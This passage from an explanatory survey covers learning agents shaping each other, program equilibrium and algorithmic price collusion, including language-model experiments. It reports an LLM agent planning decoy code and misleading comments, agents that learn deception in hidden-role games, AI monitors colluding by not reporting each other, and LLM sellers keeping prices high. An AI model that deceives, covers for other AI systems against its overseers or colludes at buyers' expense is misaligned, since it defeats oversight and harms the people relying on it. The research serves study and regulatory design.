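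The third step was less reliable with actor-critic. Pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later went back to defecting, depending on the random starting conditions. The agents had small networks, with a memory of 128 numbers, and every game had exactly 100 rounds. The researchers treat 100 rounds as close enough to an endless game for networks of that size. More capable learners might learn to defect in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back through the game.

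### Shaping a language model

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can steer another's training. Both players were copies of Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that is now old. One, the naive learner, saw the last round's moves and updated its network after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for how it affected the naive learner's updates.

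| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

In Chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, and both do badly if neither swerves. When two naive learners played, one always ended up swerving, but which one varied between runs. The shaper made sure the other player swerved. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Naive pairs ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs, whereas the shaper led its partner to hunt the stag every time. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave a shaper an extra reward for joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This shaper taught a naive learner to cooperate, and the learner earned 2.86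 instead of 1.

The main prisoner's dilemma result goes beyond extortion. A victim of Press and Dyson's strategy cooperates because it scores higher than it would by defecting, but this naive learner scored 0.10 when always defecting would have guaranteed it 1. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady while its partner kept cooperating, and finally cut back further. The partner's training apparently never led it to the better response, so a learner that explored more might have found it. Shapers did almost as well against partners that initially cooperated only about a quarter of the time. An agent given the extra information about past play, but not trained over several episodes, did not learn to shape its partner.

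These experiments used one small model, games with two actions, and moves of a single word or letter, so the models couldn't negotiate or make threats. Larger models may not be much safer. In Xie and colleagues' version of hide-and-seek, a program that modelled its opponent's learning beat the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 more heavily than it beat the 3-billion-parameter version. The larger model scored −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider, compared with −4.9 and −11.1 for the smaller one.

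### Shaping beliefs

A shaping agent can also try to change what others believe about it. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be a cooperative shop, which sets a high price 90% of the time, or an aggressive one, which does so 30% of the time. One high price from A raises B's estimate that A is cooperative to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. If A knows how B updates its beliefs, it can calculate how a series of prices would change them.

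*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) applies this idea to games in which players have hidden roles. The agent predicts how its actions will change each observer's beliefs over the next $k$ steps, and a second network estimates how valuable those beliefs are to the agent. Training then favours actions that lead to valuable beliefs. The agent gets no separate reward for deception or honesty, so it hides its role only when the game rewards doing so. The mathematics has the same structure as LOLA's, with the rival's beliefs in place of the rival's network parameters. The beliefs are far fewer than the parameters and follow a simpler updating rule.

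In Avalon, a five-player game in which two spies try to sabotage a group's missions, agents with no shaping won 34% of the time. Belief-based shaping raised this to 42% with $k = 3$ when the agent assumed that everyone saw the game as it did. When the agent instead estimated each observer's view separately, it won 56% of the time at $k = 1$ and 51% at $k = 3$. Agents using an older method that directly rewarded deception won only 24% of the time.

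Results were weaker in the other games. In Rescue-the-General, a visual game in which one side tries to kill a general before the other can rescue the general, the win rate rose from 10% to about 20% at $k = 3$, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, but dropped to 7% at $k = 5$. Sane and colleagues attribute this drop to errors in the predicted beliefs, which add up as the agent looks further ahead. In a version of the Coin Game where roles kept changing, shaping made little difference. The opponents had all trained alongside the shaping agent, so these win rates may not hold against opponents it hasn't trained with.

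### One-sided and mutual modelling

These models and experiments suggest that an agent that models a rival's learning will exploit that rival unless the rival does the same, and that two agents that model each other can learn to cooperate. Matching pennies, where cooperation is impossible, shows the effect of one-sided modelling most clearly. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper won almost every round against a naive learner, while pairs of Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents nearly always settled on the equilibrium, where neither has an advantage. Outside these small games, stronger agents have gained at weaker ones' expense in real bargaining, and language-model sellers have undercut rivals that learn more slowly.

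An agent that is shaped by another without shaping it back isn't always harmed, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner facing LOLA and the cooperating victim of extortion both did better than they would have under joint defection, and only the language-model learner did worse. In the stag hunt, where the players' interests largely agree, one-sided shaping helped both players equally. The payoffs therefore determine whether the shaper has any reason to exploit its partner, and the partner's ability to find a better response limits how much the shaper can take.

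The evidence that mutual modelling leads to cooperation comes mostly from two-player games with two actions and from small networks, and even there agents sometimes failed to cooperate. In larger groups, it is also harder to punish one agent without hurting others. If six shops sell kettles, shop A can't cut its price to punish shop B without also hurting the other four, which may learn to respond as if the cut were aimed at them. Avalon and Rescue-the-General have more players, but those experiments measured how often a shaping agent won, so they can't show whether several shaping agents would learn to cooperate.

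The kettle shops' customers would rank these outcomes in the opposite order. Two naive learners would always charge them the low price. If one shop extorted with a factor of 3 and the other cooperated fully, customers could buy at a low price in 4 months out of 11. If the shops shaped each other into lasting cooperation, customers would pay the high price every month.

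## Agents that can read each other's code or recognise their own kind

Retaliation and shaping both take time, because a shop has to see its rival's past prices, or learn from them, before it has a reason to cooperate. If each shop's software can read the other's code before setting a price, cooperation can be stable even in a single round.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the text of all the submitted programs before it outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the players' choice of programs. Tennenholtz's main example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

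Suppose both kettle shops submit this program. The texts match, so both price high and earn 3. If A's owner submits anything else, the texts differ, B prices low, and A earns at most 1. In the ordinary game, A could earn 5 by undercutting because B's price stayed high when A changed its own. Here, B's program responds to the change in A's text before either shop sets a price. This works even if the shops never meet again, but neither owner can be able to swap programs after the other has read the first one.

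The program compares texts, not behaviour. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment, which the computer ignores, is enough to make the original program defect against the new version. Two owners who had the same idea but wrote it in different programming languages would also end up with low prices. An owner could add a list of acceptable variants, but would have to know them all in advance.

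### Threats written into code

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for games played once. As in repeated games, players can follow any set of strategies in equilibrium if each gets at least what it could secure on its own. Every player submits the same program, which lists a strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. The players follow the listed strategies if all the programs match, but if one player's program differs, the others punish that player.

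For example, the kettle shops could reach the lopsided deal from the repeated game, worth 4 to A and 1.5 to B, in a single round. Their program would have B price high while A tosses a coin to choose between the high and low price. Two programs that always price low are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Some program equilibria are worse for every player than the ordinary equilibrium, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. In the quantity game described earlier, shops that choose at the same time each stock 4 kettles and earn \$16. If both instead submit a program that stocks 5 kettles when the other program is identical and 12 when it isn't, each earns \$10. Neither can earn more by switching programs, because the other shop would then stock 12 kettles, enough to push the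 price down to cost. A shop choosing its stock on the day might not carry out this threat, since it would lose its own profit too, but a program that has already been submitted carries it out automatically. The buyers benefit from this equilibrium, with their gain rising from \$32 to \$50.

### Cooperation by proof

A program that responds to what the other program does is less fragile than one that checks its text. But if two programs each run the other and copy its choice, they will simulate each other forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) discuss a fix in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Each program cooperates with a small probability $\epsilon$ without simulating the other, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. The chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating, and every program in the chain copies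 that choice. With three players, each simulation has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues present FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

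It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both might fail to find a proof and defect. Let $a$ be the statement that A prices high against B, $b$ the statement that B prices high against A, and $\Box x$ the statement that $x$ has a proof. The programs' code establishes that

$$\Box b \to a, \qquad \Box a \to b.$$

A proof that both price high would contain a proof of each half, and each program would then act on the half about its rival. Therefore

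$$\Box(a \wedge b) \to (a \wedge b).$$

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove $\Box x \to x$, it can also prove $x$. With $x = a \wedge b$, this means there is a proof that both shops price high. Both programs find this proof and price high.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $x$". If $\psi$ has a proof, the system can prove that it has one, and combining these two proofs gives a proof of $x$. By assumption, $x$ is true if it has a proof. So if $\psi$ has a proof, $x$ is true, which is equivalent to $\psi$. The system has therefore proved $\psi$, and $x$ follows.

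FairBots can cooperate even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages or gave them somewhat different proof systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could exploit that program at no risk. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

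| Program | Its exact copy | Same rule, different code | Always prices high | Always prices low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, but neither can cooperate with the copy-checker, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. They also fail to get cooperation from some other programs, such as TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with a constant defector. The programs in another family, WaitFairBot, require increasingly elaborate reasoning. Any program of FairBot's general type that defects against constant defectors will fail to cooperate with those that require the most. No program can do best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes that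 particular program.

Real programs must also stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compared two programs that search for proofs up to a set length. The suspicious one defects unless it proves that its opponent will cooperate, and the trusting one cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, the trusting program cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds the proof and defects.

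When the limit is long enough, two suspicious programs cooperate for the same reason as two FairBots. Two trusting programs both defect, because by Löb's theorem each then finds a proof that the other will defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed that when a suspicious program meets a trusting one, the suspicious program defects and the trusting one cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and leaves the length of every proof unchanged, so the two must choose opposite actions. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

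### Cooperation by similarity

Reading a rival's full code is often unrealistic, especially if the rival is a neural network with billions of parameters. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether it would be enough for agents to know a single number measuring how different their programs are. An outside mediator might supply this number, or the agents might see that they came from the same code base.

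In their simplest example, each owner chooses a threshold $\theta$ for their program, which cooperates if the difference it observes between the two programs is at most $\theta$. That difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. The payoffs are 3 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, and 4 and 0 if only one defects. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If A's owner then lowers A's threshold to 0.75, A cooperates half the time. But the programs now look less alike, so B cooperates only 75% of the time, and A's expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.75.

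The same measure does not support full cooperation between the kettle shops, because undercutting a high price earns 5 instead of 4. If A's threshold falls to 0.75 and B's stays at 1, A's expected payoff rises from 3 to 3.125. The highest threshold both shops can keep is two-thirds. Each shop then prices high two-thirds of the time and earns about 2.56 on average. A measure that reacted more sharply to differences between the programs could support more cooperation.

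In principle, a single number measuring how similar two programs are can support every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, if someone designs the measure for that purpose. More natural measures rule out lopsided deals in some symmetric games. The best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if, among other conditions, the measure rates identical programs as most alike and treats both players equally. This result covers games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, such as Bill and Rose's cap exchange, but not the kettle game.

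Learners rarely find these equilibria without help. Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation paid −1 and full defection −5. Networks that only took turns adapting to each other ended up defecting in all 26 runs. The researchers then trained networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents before pairing them. These pairs reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, with an average payoff of about −2.77 across all 28. They cooperated almost fully at first but soon unlearned some of that cooperation.

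### Causing a copy's choice and making the same one

In all these games, the owner of shop A can change what B does, because B's program receives information about A's. Two copies that can't inspect each other don't have this influence, but Barasz and colleagues quote an argument that they should cooperate anyway. According to the argument, each player can reason that the other is just like it and will make the same choice, and both do better if they cooperate than if they defect.

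In this argument, A's choice is evidence about B's. If A thinks that B will make the same choice with probability $p$, A's expected payoff is $3p$ from pricing high and $p + 5(1-p)$ from pricing low, so pricing high is better when $p$ is above 5/7. The usual objection is that A's choice doesn't cause B's, and A earns more by pricing low whatever B does.

Philosophers have the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing \$1,000. The closed box contains \$1 million only if a reliable predictor predicted that you would take it alone. Some philosophers favour taking just the closed box, because that choice is good evidence that the million is there. Others favour taking both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both gets you \$1,000 more either way.

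Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question by asking which program an owner should submit. If B's program can detect a change in A's, A's owner influences B causally by changing A's program. If the two shops just happen to run the same software, replacing A's copy doesn't affect B's, and A's owner gains by undercutting B. A vendor that writes the software for both shops controls both prices, which matters in markets where sellers run the same model. Identical agents don't necessarily cooperate, since copies can all defect at once.

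### Language models as programmers

Language models can now write such programs and read one another's. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, did best, predicting correctly 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

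The researchers then asked agents running on Kimi K2, an open model, to write programs for the Coin Game and for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the kettle shops' payoffs. Each pair of agents wrote new programs ten times. Agents could study the rival's previous program before writing, and their programs could read the rival's current code during play. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

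The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their rivals most often but did not substantially outscore them. In one Coin Game, one of these agents planned to use a decoy function and misleading comments to hide a search through its rival's likely moves. Its program contained the search, under harmless-looking names, but not the decoy or the comments.

The programs inspected each other's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, so retaliation over ten rounds may explain much of their cooperation. The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable, while in the Coin Game the plain score-maximisers took over.

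In a further test, DeepSeek-V3, another open model, was prompted to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Pairs of programs written without coordination cooperated in 85.5% of moves over 20 rounds, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. However, the prompt also recommended cooperating at first and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, so the test doesn't show that the programs cooperated because they recognised similar code.

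In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini rewrote two agents' programs in turn. Each time, the model read the other agent's code and used test results and scores to revise the program. The finished programs didn't read each other, so the model adapted to the other agent's code only before play. In three games with three actions each, the agents quickly found the best joint outcome. One of these games gave both agents 11 if they both chose the first action, but −30 if one of them chose the second instead. Results were unstable in a task where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, and average scores fell in the later stages. All four tasks were fully cooperative, so they don't show whether the method would help agents that gain by defecting.

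### When transparency enables collusion

Cooperation between agents is harmful if their job is to check each other. Suppose two AI systems are each required to report the other's misconduct. Each would gain by reporting, but both would be better off if neither reported than if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means covering for each other, which harms the people who rely on the reports.

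Duclaux and colleagues used this interpretation to study how much agents need to know about each other before they collude. They used eight simple programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and the suspicious proof-searcher. Each program received a probability for each opponent it might be facing. It cooperated if the combined probability of the programs it was willing to cooperate with met a threshold, which the researchers called its level of caution. They varied transparency from 0, where the signal revealed nothing about the other program, to 1, where it identified that program exactly.

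Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required a probability of 80%, every equilibrium was joint defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50%, the threshold was 0.14 if the signal was based on their behaviour and 0.07 if it was based on their code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only at full transparency.

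These thresholds apply to eight hand-picked programs, not to large neural networks. Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation at full transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold at partial transparency.

The same paper shows more generally that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other program observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. For example, suppose B can only test A's software on a fixed list of situations. A's owner can write software that passes every test but undercuts B in real sales, so the tests give B no reason to price high. People who want AI agents to monitor each other could therefore make collusion harder by limiting what the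 agents can learn about one another.

### Sellers that decode each other's algorithms

Bruno Salcedo's *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2015) applies similar reasoning to markets. It models firms that use algorithms to set prices in response to market conditions. A firm can't change its algorithm in the short run but can revise it occasionally, and rivals can sometimes decode the algorithm while it is still in use. Under certain conditions on how often revision and decoding are possible, the firms' joint profits are close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium.

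The kettle shops show why low prices can't last in such a market. Suppose both shops price low and A installs software that instantly matches B's price. A still earns 1 while B's price stays low, so it loses nothing by switching. Once B decodes the software, it can see that a high price would earn it 3 instead of 1, so it raises its price at the next opportunity. In Tennenholtz's game, two programs that always price low are in equilibrium because neither owner can revise a program after reading the other's. Salcedo's model allows such revisions, so one firm's algorithm can act as an offer that the other later accepts.

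The result depends on firms staying committed to their algorithms for long enough. If A could replace its software as soon as B raised its price, A would undercut B and earn 5. B would expect this and keep its price low. Real firms can often change their software quickly, although a firm that switches its pricing system only once a year fits the model better.

The assumption that rivals can decode an algorithm is also questionable. Firms usually keep their pricing code secret, and past prices don't show how an algorithm would respond to a price that nobody has charged. An algorithm that keeps learning, or a language model whose instructions change, would be even harder to decode.

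But a seller that wants to make such an offer has a reason to help its rivals understand it. A public promise to match competitors' prices does this without revealing any code. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites research from 1986 in which such promises make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, whatever the others charge. A law requiring firms to publish their pricing algorithms would help regulators inspect them, but it could also give sellers the knowledge of each other's algorithms that Salcedo's model requires.

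## Markets where every firm runs the same kind of agent

Most sellers can't read a rival's code, but they can see its prices. Researchers have therefore put copies of the same agent into simulated markets without telling them to cooperate. Each copy sees only past prices and its own sales and profit. Older experiments used programs that learn by trial and error, and newer ones use language models. Both kinds of agent often end up charging more than the competitive price, and much of the research concerns why.

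### The collusion index

The collusion index measures the sellers' profit as a share of the distance from competitive profit to joint-monopoly profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}.$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi_N$ is the profit per seller at the competitive price, and $\pi_M$ is the profit each seller would earn if a monopolist set both prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used this index in a market that later researchers have often copied. In that market, two sellers offer slightly different products that cost 1 to supply, and demand follows the same formula as in Lee's four-seller market. The benchmark prices and profits below come from *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), and the last row follows from the demand formula.

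| | Competitive | Joint monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.473 | 1.925 |
| Profit per seller | 0.2229 | 0.3375 |
| Potential buyers who go without | 6% | 27% |

If each seller earns 0.30, the index is (0.30 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.67. The index doesn't measure the effect on buyers. When it rises from 0 to 1, the two sellers together gain 0.23 per potential buyer, while the buyers lose 0.39 in consumer surplus, by the standard measure for this kind of demand.

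A high index doesn't prove that the sellers are cooperating. Two kettle shops that each toss a coin to set their price average a profit of 2.25, which gives an index of 0.625 because competitive profit is 1 and joint-monopoly profit is 3. Calvano and colleagues' sellers also scored fairly high at the start of training, when they were choosing prices at random. In real markets, prices may be high because one retailer updates its prices faster than another, as in Brown and MacKay's model. They may also be high because a program that ignores competitors underestimates how many customers a price rise will lose.

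Calvano and colleagues point to a case in which firms restricted output but probably weren't cooperating. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak simulated Q-learning firms that chose how much to produce. The firms produced less than the competitive amount, and less still when they had no memory and didn't value future profits. Without memory, firms can't retaliate, and they have no reason to fear retaliation if they don't value future profits.

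The cause of high prices affects how long they are likely to last. If an agent has merely failed to discover that a price cut would be profitable, a better agent will discover it and prices will fall. But a better agent will leave prices high if a rival's retaliation would make a cut unprofitable.

### The deviation test

Researchers use the deviation test to try to tell these cases apart. They train the agents until prices settle, then force one seller to cut its price for one period. The rival follows its learned strategy throughout, and the first seller returns to its own after the forced cut. The researchers record whether the rival also cuts its price, whether prices recover, and whether the first seller earned more overall than it would have without the cut.

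Comparing profits is essential. Suppose both kettle shops price high after any month in which their prices matched, and low after any month in which they differed. If A undercuts B once, both price low the next month and high again the month after. A gains 2 from undercutting and loses 2 a month later, so undercutting is profitable for any shop that prefers earlier profit, even though the pattern looks like punishment followed by forgiveness.

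### Sellers that learn by trial and error

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run value of each price in each situation. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, the situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous period. Each seller could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller's table therefore covered 225 situations and held 3,375 estimates.

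After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, the seller earns a profit $\pi$, sees the new situation $s'$, and updates one entry in its table:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience, and $\delta$ is the discount factor. Calvano and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.15 and $\delta$ to 0.95. Suppose a kettle shop values a high price at 50 after a month in which both shops priced high. It charges that price, earns 3, and reaches a situation where its highest estimate for any price is 52. The new estimate is 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × (3 + 0.95 × 52), or about 50.4.

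A seller that always charged the price with the highest estimate might never try the others. Calvano and colleagues therefore had each seller choose its price at random with a probability that began at 100% and slowly shrank. In the main experiment, the probability was 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. They ran 1,000 sessions and stopped each one once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

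The sellers reached an average index of 0.85, and the average stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. In 28% of sessions both sellers settled on the same constant price, and in 37% they settled on different constant prices. In the rest, prices cycled. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

In the deviation test, the rival usually responded by cutting its own price, and prices typically recovered within five to seven periods. For example, when both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average. After a small forced cut, both sellers went even lower in the next period before prices recovered, which is consistent with punishment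 and hard to explain as prices simply drifting back to a stable level.

The sellers never learned the grim trigger, since a single random price cut during training would have left both stuck with low prices.

Calvano and colleagues also tested sellers with less ability or reason to retaliate. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just below the patience threshold for this market, the index fell to 0.16. Sellers with no memory of past prices also earned close to competitive profits. These results are good evidence that the high prices in the main experiment depended on retaliation.

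At the middle of the range of settings, a training session lasted 850,000 periods on average, which is about eight years if sellers change prices every five minutes and more than 2,300 years if they change them daily. Firms could train their software in a simulation first, but little of what it learned would carry over to a new rival. When the researchers paired trained sellers with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its earlier level.

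### Retaliation or incomplete learning?

A seller's table of estimates can keep its price high for two different reasons. Suppose both kettle shops charge the high price and have stopped experimenting. With a discount factor of 0.95, each shop's estimate for the high price approaches 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. Each shop will keep charging that price as long as its estimate for the low price is below 60.

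If the rival would retaliate forever, undercutting is worth only 5 + 0.95 × 20 = 24, and the shop is right to avoid it. But if the rival wouldn't react at all, undercutting is worth at least 62. The shop may still estimate its value at 55, perhaps because it last tried a low price when its rival was also pricing low. It updates this estimate only when it charges the low price again in the same situation, so it never corrects the mistake once it stops experimenting. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) gives general conditions on such estimates under which Q-learning sellers that have reached high prices never leave them.

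Several critics think that incomplete learning explains many of the high prices. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, studied algorithms that operate batteries in a market solely to maximise profit. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which the researchers argue could result from poor exploration rather than sophistication. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, found that more thorough exploration can lead such algorithms to compete, which suggests that better algorithms might lower prices.

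Den Boer and colleagues examined a version of Calvano and colleagues' market with only two prices, so they could work out every strategy that rewards high prices and punishes low ones. The sellers didn't reliably learn these strategies, and many of the high prices came from other strategies. The critics also show that strategies that aren't collusive can produce the same pattern of price cuts and recovery in the deviation test, as the kettle shops' matching rule did above.

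This objection is strong against conclusions drawn from the pattern of prices alone. It is weaker against Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, which also measured profits and found that the price cuts nearly always lost money. But that test covered only forced cuts by one seller, mostly lasting a single period. A full check against every possible strategy found that both sellers were playing best responses in only about half the sessions. When they weren't, they usually lost very little.

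The dispute also concerns how the sellers explore. As den Boer and colleagues recount, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let sellers update their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, using what those prices would have earned. These sellers learned competitive prices. Asker and colleagues also studied sellers that updated only their estimate for the price they had charged, as Calvano and colleagues' sellers did. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that these second sellers explored mechanically while their own explored at random, and that random exploration leads to genuinely collusive strategies.

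Whichever explanation is right, Q-learning is unattractive to a firm because it is slow. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 periods from now is worth only 0.6% as much as profit today, so a firm would gain almost nothing from high prices that arrive after 850,000 periods. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that don't matter to the firm's objective. A firm that changes prices very often could have a higher discount factor per period, but its rival would still have to use the same slow method throughout the learning period.

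Buyers pay the same high price whether retaliation or a mistaken estimate sustains it, but the remedies differ. Hiding each seller's prices from the others would weaken retaliation but do little to correct the estimate. More experimentation could correct the estimate, but it could also help patient sellers learn to retaliate.

### High prices without threats

Prices can also stay high when neither seller makes threats and both are optimising. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) covers recent findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, gives a theoretical result about a seller that uses a standard learning algorithm to do at least as well as any fixed price would have done. If a second seller chooses prices to suit that learner, prices can end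 up far above the competitive level, even if the second seller never reacts to the first.

The kettle shops show how. Suppose again that each kettle costs \$20, ten buyers value one at \$50, and all of them go to the cheaper shop. If the shops can undercut each other by any amount, the competitive price is \$20. Shop A uses the learning algorithm. Every month, shop B draws its price at random from the same fixed distribution, in which the chance that B's profit per kettle is above $m$ dollars is

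$$\frac{11.04}{m} \quad \text{for } 11.04 \le m < 30.$$

B always charges at least \$31.04, and in 37% of months it charges the full \$50. If A sets a price that would earn it a profit of $m$ per kettle, it makes a sale only when B charges more, which happens with probability $11.04/m$. A therefore earns an average of $m \times 11.04/m$, or \$11.04 per buyer, at every price in this range. B can adjust the odds very slightly to make a price just under \$50 the best one for A.

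A then learns to charge almost \$50 and sells whenever B charges \$50. B sells in the other 63% of months and also averages \$11.04 per buyer. Buyers pay about \$42 on average for a kettle that would cost \$20 under competition.

B isn't threatening A, because its prices don't depend on A's. No other price would earn A more against B, so A isn't making a mistake. B gives up a short-term gain. It could take every sale by always charging slightly less than A, but A would then learn to undercut it. B is shaping a naive learner, in this case at the buyers' expense.

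Shops with the same software can reach high prices in an even simpler way. Suppose both shops run identical programs that start with the same estimates and make no random choices. They will always pick the same price, so a high price will earn each shop 3 and a low one will earn it 1. Both programs will learn to price high without ever trying to undercut the other, which would earn 5. This stops working if the shops start at different times or experiment independently. A rule against retaliatory algorithms would not catch these shops or shop B.

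### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the long training that makes Q-learning impractical. Firms including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have begun to use generative AI for pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in the same two-seller market and multiplied sales and profits by 100 to give more natural numbers.

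In each of 300 periods, a language-model agent received its unit cost, a price no customer would exceed, and up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also received two files it had written in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. It then explained its reasoning, rewrote the files and set a price. The instructions didn't describe the demand formula, mention retaliation, suggest cooperation or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

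The researchers first had several models set prices as the only seller, since testing competition between models that can't price well alone would reveal little. Only OpenAI's GPT-4, now a very old model, found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. They then ran 21 two-seller markets with each of two prompts, called here the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. In both, they told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many strategies. In the profit prompt, they added that the agent shouldn't take actions that undermine profitability. In the undercutting prompt, they invited risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more.

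With both prompts, GPT-4 set prices above the competitive level. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The difference doesn't seem to come from the information in the undercutting prompt. When the researchers asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20.

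The newest version of the paper also includes a February 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods, with indices calculated from the reported profits.

| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, same prompt but told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
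| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Joint-monopoly benchmark | 1.93 | 33.8 | 1 |

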